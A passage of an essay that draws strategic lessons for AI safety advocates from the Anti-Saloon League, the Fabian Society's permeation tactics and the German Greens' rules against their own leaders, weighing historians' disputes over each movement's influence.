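Jack Goldstone reanalysed the study's data in 1980 and argued that a group's organisation and tactics made little difference to when it succeeded. He found that groups that did not try to displace anyone tended to win in the end, often during a war or an economic crisis. Gamson disputed this. In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof reanalysed the data with better statistical methods and found that avoiding internal factions and not trying to displace an opponent mattered most, and that having a single issue mattered less. The sample of 53 groups is too small to separate many causes, and because it came from history books, it probably leaves out many failures that nobody wrote about.

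The League's history gives some support to Goldstone, because a war hastened its victory and a depression hastened its defeat. However, the League could use the war only because it already had an organisation in every state and a majority in Congress. If an AI disaster creates a similar opening, advocates who already have a drafted bill and sponsors in both parties will be much better placed than those who start then.

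### What AI safety advocates could copy

The League's narrow focus is the easiest thing to copy. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives the example of an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform, so people stop believing the warning. The League would have agreed, but in private it worked with suffragists, progressives and southern racists. These alliances won votes, but some of them made the cause repellent to people whose support it later needed.

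The League's allies did not have to agree about why alcohol was bad. The Klan hated immigrants who drank, while the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, thought employers used drink to keep workers docile. Both could support closing the saloons. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* expresses doubt that striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence could settle on one goal. The League's experience suggests that their different motives are less of an obstacle than their different remedies, because a copyright law does not address extinction and a moratorium on data centres does not help screenwriters.

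A simple demand can also conceal disagreement. The League didn't have the problem with changing demands that Leicht expects an AI safety movement to have. It asked for much the same thing for 26 years, but in 1919 its supporters discovered that they had meant different things by it. Advocates who build a coalition around "regulating AI" would be wise to settle early whether that includes blocking a model's release.

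Rules on AI should be easier to enforce than Prohibition was, at least for now. Anyone with fruit and a barrel can make alcohol, but only a few companies can spend $100 million on training a model. Enforcing rules on those companies requires a competent regulator rather than thousands of raids. Models that people can download and run themselves are more like home brewing, and a ban on using them could fail for the same reasons. Prohibition also took away something people already enjoyed. A rule that delays the next model takes less from the public than one that withdraws a model millions of people use every day.

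The AI super PACs have tried to copy the League's deterrence, most openly in Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores. But they threaten politicians with advertising, which opponents can counter by spending money of their own. Candidates can also avoid the subject, as Leicht says some have done. The League made that difficult by asking candidates to commit to a position, and its voters would remember the answer at the next election.

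AI safety advocates have no equivalent of those voters. A bloc of 3% of the voters in every House district, at 250,000 voters per district, would take about 3.3 million people, and about 1,850 people answered the 2024 effective altruism survey. Advocates also have nothing like a church, where the same people meet every week for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Unions come closest, and the Pittsburgh coalition includes two. In a single primary with 90,000 voters, 3% is 2,700 people. Valerie Foushee's lead in her 2026 primary was smaller than that, so a few large union branches voting together could have decided it.

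## The Fabian Society and the German Greens

The Fabian Society, a group of middle-class British socialists founded in 1884, supplied research, draft proposals and people to whichever politicians would use them. It never had a bloc of voters like the Anti-Saloon League's. The German Greens, by contrast, began as a protest party in 1980 and entered the federal government 18 years later by winning votes of their own. The Fabians put great trust in experts, while the Greens distrusted all leaders and wrote rules to restrain their own.

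### How permeation worked

The Society took its name from Fabius, a Roman general known for his delaying tactics. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2018), which discusses a history by the Society's co-founder Edward Pease, gives its total budget for 1886 as £35. Members often met in one another's houses. The most important members were the playwright George Bernard Shaw and Sidney Webb, a civil servant who found figures on poverty in obscure government records. In 1889 Shaw edited a book of the Society's lectures. Courtemanche's *On the Publication of Fabian Essays in Socialism, December 1889* describes the book as a surprise bestseller that aimed to make socialism palatable to a suspicious public.

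The Fabians called their method permeation, but they disagreed about what it meant. Bevir (1996), in *Fabianism, permeation and Independent Labour*, distinguishes two versions. Shaw wanted socialists to join Liberal groups and draw the radicals away into a new workers' party. Webb instead wanted to give expert advice to the people already in power. He thought nothing happened in England without the consent of a practical class of Londoners, "not 2000 in number".

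Bevir's later chapter, *Varieties of Permeation*, quotes a letter in which Webb explains one of his tactics. John Morley, the Liberal MP for Newcastle, sympathised with the socialists' aims but would not study social questions because his constituents weren't interested in them. Webb advised Pease to work inside the Newcastle Liberal association and get resolutions passed at ward meetings, so that Morley would take up the questions. This way, a few active members could make an MP believe that many voters cared. Anton Leicht's warning about organised calls to legislators applies here, since Morley might have felt deceived if he had learned who was behind the resolutions.

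The Fabians also looked for talent. When a capable newcomer came to a local meeting, an older member might suggest standing for the school board and explain how. After Carrick Flynn's defeat, one of his supporters gave effective altruists similar advice.

In 1893 Shaw and Webb lost patience with the Liberal government, which had not carried out its programme. They published an article telling workers to abandon the Liberals and finance 50 candidates of their own. Shaw and Webb had no one else to work with when they attacked their Liberal allies, and the trade unions did not provide enough money. Friendly ministers felt aggrieved, and several Liberals left the Society.

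### London's schools and the London School of Economics

Webb had more success in local government. He joined the London County Council in 1892 and chaired its committee on technical education, while two other Fabians chaired committees of the separate London School Board, as The Victorian Web's *Educate, Agitate, Organize* notes. He wanted a single elected council to run all the schools in each area. Arthur Balfour's Conservative government adopted this principle in a 1902 act that abolished the school boards outside London, and extended it to London in 1903.

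Downing writes in *Permeating politics*, which the Society itself published, that the Fabians publicly claimed credit for parts of the London act. Critics on the left and right denounced this as "Tory Fabianism". The acts also used local taxes to support church schools, which infuriated the Nonconformist Protestants who were among the Liberals' most loyal voters. The Fabians were badly placed to benefit when the Liberals and Labour won the 1906 election because, according to The Spectator (1934), they had lost the trust of both parties by supporting the education act and the Boer War. Their willingness to work with any party helped bring about one lasting reform but reduced their influence over the next government.

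Henry Hutchinson, a Fabian from Derby, died in 1894 and left about £20,000 to advance the Society's work. Webb used much of it to found the London School of Economics (LSE), which opened in 1895. Some Fabians objected that Hutchinson had wanted to pay for socialist propaganda. Webb replied in effect that impartial research would lead people to socialism. He chose William Hewins as the first director, who was not a socialist and later became a Conservative MP. The LSE employed Friedrich Hayek, one of the century's best-known critics of socialism, from 1931.

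The School was therefore an unreliable way to spread the founders' opinions. But it trained many officials, and politicians of every party could use its research because the founders did not control it. Donors who want an AI research institute to have the same standing would have to let it hire people who think the risk is exaggerated.

### How much the Fabians caused

In 1887 the Fabians published a list of demands called the True Radical Programme. Slate Star Codex observes that the list resembles the policies of an average modern democracy and says of the demands, "they got them all." That slightly overstates the Fabians' success, and some of the demands took a very long time to win.

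| Demand | When Parliament acted | Years after 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries for MPs | 1911 | 24 |
| Votes for women on the same terms as men | 1928 | 41 |
| Public ownership of the railways | 1947 | 60 |
| An eight-hour day for all workers | Never (miners won one in 1908) | |

These demands also predate the Fabians. The Chartists, a mass working-class movement, called for salaries for MPs in 1838, and John Stuart Mill proposed in Parliament in 1867 that women be given the vote. The Society's counterfactual effect is how many years sooner the reforms came because of its work, and nobody has measured that.

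The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm thought the Fabians had little effect, according to a summary of his essay in Past Tense (2018), a blog on radical history. The Fabians claimed to have kept revolutionary Marxism out of Britain, inspired the Labour Party and laid the foundations of the welfare state. Hobsbawm answered that British Marxism had always been weak, that the Fabians had opposed an independent workers' party, and that policymakers respected the Webbs' facts but rarely adopted their proposals. He attributed the Society's reputation partly to good publicity, since a tenth of its male members in 1892 were journalists.

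The short-term results of the campaign against the Poor Law support him. Sidney Webb and his wife Beatrice wanted to abolish the workhouse, where the destitute received help in degrading conditions, and replace it with specialised public services. Webb and Webb (1909), in *The "Break-Up" of the Poor-Law*, announced a national committee to promote the plan. The Liberal government ignored most of it and in 1911 introduced national insurance, which the Webbs disliked. But Clement Attlee worked on their campaign, and William Beveridge, an expert on unemployment, got his start in government partly because the Webbs introduced him to Winston Churchill. In the 1940s Beveridge designed much of the modern welfare state, and Attlee's government built it. Permeation may have had its largest effect on people who came to power more than 30 years later.

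Ross (1966), in *Right Book Club*, reports that the historian A. M. McBriar also doubted the Fabians' influence, finding that permeation mostly failed before 1918 and that the Society deserves no credit for creating the Labour Party. Ross was writing for a Marxist journal that had its own reasons to belittle the Fabians. A published summary of McBriar's *Fabian Socialism and English Politics* (1962) does credit them with indirect achievements, including LSE and old-age pensions. Both accounts could be accurate, since a group can fail to steer any party and still affect particular laws.

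Bevir thinks both admirers and sceptics wrongly treat the Fabians as a single body with a single strategy. Many members wanted a workers' party, and some helped to found one. This weakens Hobsbawm's charge that the Fabians opposed such a party, but also makes it harder to credit permeation with Labour's rise.

The Society's influence on Labour is much clearer after the party's founding. In 1918 Sidney Webb helped draft the party's constitution, which committed it to common ownership of industry. By 1945 most Labour MPs belonged to the Society, according to Past Tense. Their membership shows how respectable the Society had become, but it is weak evidence that the Fabians had changed anyone's mind, because ambitious politicians often join respectable societies.

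### Eugenics and the Soviet Union

Leading Fabians also made serious errors of judgement. In a 1907 tract on the falling birth rate, Sidney Webb worried that thrifty and educated families were having fewer children while Irish Catholics, Jewish immigrants and the very poor were not. He proposed public support for mothers, partly to encourage births in the families he preferred. Shaw said in a 1910 lecture that eugenics would eventually lead to wide use of the "lethal chamber", though some readers think he was satirising the idea.

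Educated people of every party believed in eugenics at the time, so supporting it was not a fault peculiar to the Fabians. But some of their contemporaries saw the danger. When Parliament debated a bill in 1913 to let the authorities confine people classed as mentally deficient, Josiah Wedgwood, then a Liberal MP, opposed it, arguing that it would imprison people who had committed no crime. He could object without knowing any biology, by asking who would gain power over whom. Richard Ngo thinks people are right to ask the same question about AI safety proposals.

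The Webbs' praise of the Soviet Union is harder to excuse. They toured the country in 1932 and published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?* in 1935. They removed the question mark for the 1937 edition, when Stalin's purges were near their height. The book played down the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions of people. Malcolm Muggeridge, the husband of Beatrice's niece, had reported on the famine for the *Manchester Guardian*, but Beatrice did not believe him.

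Cairns (1963), in *Heritage?*, another review of McBriar, argues that the Fabians' pragmatism and lack of sympathy with the working class led them to flirt with several distasteful ideas, including neo-fascism. Past Tense connects the enthusiasm for the Soviet Union to the Webbs' idea of socialism, in which trained managers would run the economy for everyone's benefit. That explanation is plausible, because the Webbs saw the Soviet Union as the planned society they had long recommended and relied heavily on what Soviet officials told them.

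Confidence in experts does not always lead people to admire a dictator, though. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a friend of the Webbs and as much an intellectual as they were, visited Soviet Russia in 1920 and came home appalled. The Webbs' confidence probably removed a safeguard instead. If you think good administration matters more than elections or a free press, you have less reason to worry when a country has neither.

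### What effective altruists have written about the Fabians

*The Fabian society was weirdly similar to the EA movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that passages of the Slate Star Codex review could just as well describe effective altruism, including the complaint that the Society was a talking club for the privileged. A reader added that the Fabians' founding of LSE resembled a project effective altruists were then discussing, to create a new university. Scott Alexander, who wrote the review, said he had originally planned to compare the Fabians with the AI safety movement. He thought the rationalist community, which overlaps with that movement, was much worse organised than the Fabians.

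A later forum post recommended permeation to effective altruists and suggested cultivating contacts in government. One reader objected, much as Hobsbawm had, that a list of Fabian goals that were later achieved does not show that the Fabians were responsible. The author replied with specific cases, including the 1902 education act and Labour's 1918 constitution. He also reported that Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, had told him the movement's founders were not explicitly inspired by the Fabians.

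These writers concentrate on how the Fabians recruited people and spread ideas. They say much less about the Webbs' support for eugenics and Stalin, although that history may be more useful to people who already know how to recruit.

### The Greens' rules against their own leaders

The Greens grew out of campaigns against nuclear power stations and nuclear missiles. Petra Kelly, their best-known founder, called them an "anti-party party". In 1983 they won 5.6% of the vote and 28 seats in the Bundestag, the German parliament. They expected power to corrupt their members of parliament, so they had adopted rules to prevent it.

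| Rule | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| MPs hand their seats to successors after two years | Extended to a full four-year term in 1986, abandoned in 1991 |
| MPs keep a skilled worker's wage and give away the rest | Relaxed, though MPs still pay part of their salaries to the party |
| Nobody holds a party office and a parliamentary seat at once | Relaxed in 2003 for some members of the party executive |
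| Several people share the leadership | Still in force, with two chairs |
| Women get at least half the places on candidate lists (from 1986) | Still in force |

Rotation failed first. Most of the MPs resigned in 1985 as they had promised, but Kelly refused, and the party could not force her out because the German constitution protects an MP's freedom to follow her conscience. Those who did leave had only just learned how parliament worked, while the civil servants and rival politicians they faced had decades of experience. The MPs and their successors had worked side by side for two years, often in the same office, and the two groups quarrelled. Reporters also kept calling the famous members, so they could keep their influence after losing their seats.

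In December 1990 the West German Greens fell to 4.8% and lost all their seats, because a party generally needs 5% to enter the Bundestag. Reformers used the defeat to make changes they already wanted, and the next year the party ended rotation and made its leadership more professional. But the party probably lost more because it campaigned on the climate during an election about German reunification, which many of its members had opposed, than because of its amateur organisation.

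### Fundis and Realos

By then the party had split into two camps. The Fundis (fundamentalists) thought that joining a government would make the Greens share responsibility for a system they wanted to replace. The Realos (realists) answered that the party would never close a nuclear reactor unless it governed.

The Greens had already joined a government in the state of Hesse, where Joschka Fischer, a Realo, became environment minister in December 1985 in a coalition with the Social Democrats. The coalition broke up 14 months later over a plutonium factory. Fundis took this as proof that the larger party would never give way on nuclear power. Realos noted that voters now treated the Greens as a possible party of government, and the Greens increased their vote at the next state election.

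The argument ended partly because several leading Fundis, including Jutta Ditfurth, quit around the time of the 1991 reforms. Anyone who had joined to oppose all governments now had little reason to stay, and each departure made the next compromise easier to pass.

### Kosovo and the price of a coalition

In September 1998 the Greens won 6.7% of the vote and formed a national government with Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats. Fischer became foreign minister. Within months he had to decide whether to support NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, whose forces were killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. Non-violence was one of the party's four founding principles, and the United Nations had not authorised the attack. German aircraft still took part from March 1999, in the country's first combat mission since 1945.

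At a special party congress in Bielefeld that May, a protester threw a bag of red paint at Fischer and burst his eardrum. Fischer told the delegates that he had learned two lessons from German history, never again war and never again Auschwitz, and that the second now required force. The delegates rejected a demand to end the bombing permanently and voted 444 to 318 for the leadership's motion to seek only a temporary halt.

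We cannot tell from the vote whether office had corrupted the party, because Fischer would have made the same speech whether he sincerely feared genocide or wanted to keep his job. The Greens were clearly in a weak position, though. The Social Democrats had 298 of 669 seats and needed 37 more for a majority. The Greens' 47 seats were enough, but so were the 43 held by the Free Democrats, a pro-business party. If the Greens had left the coalition over Kosovo, Schröder could have sought another partner and continued the war.

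Schröder used this advantage openly in November 2001, when he tied a vote on sending troops to Afghanistan to a vote of confidence in his government. Eight Green MPs opposed the deployment. If all eight had voted against it, the government would have fallen, so four voted in favour, and Schröder won with two votes to spare.

### The nuclear phase-out

The Greens got much more of what they wanted on energy. In June 2000 the government agreed with the electricity companies to close Germany's 19 nuclear power stations. Each could produce a fixed amount of electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, and would then shut down. The companies accepted this in return for the government's promise not to disrupt the plants in the meantime. Parliament put the agreement into law in 2002 and banned new reactors. Many activists thought the phase-out was far too slow, and only two plants closed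 before the coalition lost office in 2005.

In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government amended the law to extend the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Merkel shut eight reactors and returned to a phase-out, which parliament approved by 513 votes to 79. The Greens were back in government in 2022 when Russia cut off gas supplies, and they reluctantly kept the last three reactors running for a few more months. The three closed in April 2023.

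The Greens were out of government in 2011 and lacked the votes to restore the nuclear phase-out. The government changed its position after the Fukushima accident, and it could act quickly because a detailed plan already existed and the public was already sceptical of nuclear power. The First World War similarly helped the Anti-Saloon League, which was already organised.

The nuclear phase-out may also have been a mistake. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal and other fossil fuels had replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Supporters of the phase-out answer that the same coalition passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed prices for renewable power. Renewables rose from about 6% of German electricity use that year to more than half in 2023, and German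 demand helped to make solar panels cheap everywhere. But Germany could have subsidised solar power and closed its coal plants before its reactors. The Greens would have found that very hard to adopt, because their party grew out of the campaign against nuclear power.

### Whether Michels was right

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that every large organisation comes under the rule of a few leaders. He studied mainly the German Social Democrats, because they professed democracy more strongly than other parties. He wrote that thousands of members can't decide everything together, so they delegate. The people they choose gain experience, contacts and control of information, and become hard to replace. They then start to care more about preserving the organisation and their own positions than about its original aims.

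The Greens are a hard test for this claim because they knew the danger and wrote rules against it. Much of their history still fits the claim. As Michels would have predicted, they abandoned rotation because experienced people are more useful than beginners. Fischer dominated the party for years without chairing it. His power came from his fame and his ministry, which rules about party offices did not cover and party members had no direct way to take away.

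Other events count against Michels. In late 2002 the party's two chairs, Claudia Roth and Fritz Kuhn, wanted to stay on as chairs while keeping the parliamentary seats they had just won, which a party rule prohibited. A majority of delegates agreed, but changing the rule required two-thirds, so both had to give up the chair. Members later approved a milder version of the change in a ballot. In 2007, with the party in opposition, delegates at Göttingen defeated their leaders over the military mission in Afghanistan, though some MPs voted for the mission anyway. Robert Habeck and Annalena Baerbock gave up the party chairs after they became ministers in December 2021, more than 40 years after the party's founding.

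Michels's claim is too strong if it means that leaders always win. It fits better to say that leaders usually win when the party would lose office by defying them. The Greens voted on Kosovo in 1999 and Afghanistan in 2001 under that threat, but they were out of government when delegates met at Göttingen. This weaker claim also avoids a problem with Michels's argument, which can be made to fit any result because he could treat members' consent as further proof that leaders had manipulated them. Vitalik Buterin found the same fault in "gain power now, do good later".

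The rules that lasted did the party little harm and were easy to check. Under a ban on holding two posts, someone else can do the second job, and anyone can see whether a politician has kept the rule. Rotation was just as easy to check, but it forced out the party's most experienced MPs every two years. AI safety groups that want to restrain their own leaders would do better to copy the ban on holding two posts. They could, for example, stop grant-makers from sitting on the boards of groups they fund.

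Even this would be difficult in effective altruism, which has no formal members who could vote for such a rule. Jo Freeman, an American feminist, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) that groups without official leaders acquire unofficial ones whom nobody can remove. Fischer's career shows that this can happen even in a party with many rules. The people who control the money in a movement without votes face less resistance than he did.

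### How far AI safety advocates resemble either movement

Advocates who place fellows in Washington or help legislators write bills resemble the Fabians more than the Greens. The Fabian Society had roughly 1,900 members in the early 1890s, about as many as answered the 2024 survey of effective altruists. Both groups are well educated, fond of statistics and willing to work with politicians who do not share their philosophy.

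Unlike effective altruists, the early Fabians had almost no money, so nobody could plausibly accuse a billionaire of buying their influence. They also believed that history was moving slowly in their direction and could wait decades for a student to become a minister. Many AI safety advocates expect dangerous systems within a few years, so the Fabians' most successful form of permeation, training people who later came to power, may take too long for them. Supplying proposals to the government of the day is quicker but has a weaker record.

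The Greens' route is mostly closed to Americans. Under Germany's proportional system, the Greens won 28 seats with 5.6% of the vote, while a party with 5.6% in every American district would win none. Some other countries make it easier. In the Netherlands, a party needs only enough votes for one of parliament's 150 seats, about 0.67% of the total. The Party for the Animals, founded in 2002 for a cause that many effective altruists share, won two seats there in 2006. An AI safety party could aim for the same, and voters would at least know what it stood for.

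Such a party would soon have to make bargains like those of the Greens, who accepted two military missions and cuts to unemployment benefits that many of their voters hated in return for the phase-out and support for renewable energy. A small AI safety party in a coalition might win mandatory audits and then have to vote for a war. The Fabians avoided most bargains of that kind because they did not have to hold a government together, but they had no control over what politicians did with their advice. Members of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in Congress also avoid them, since they can cooperate on AI and vote with their own parties on everything else.
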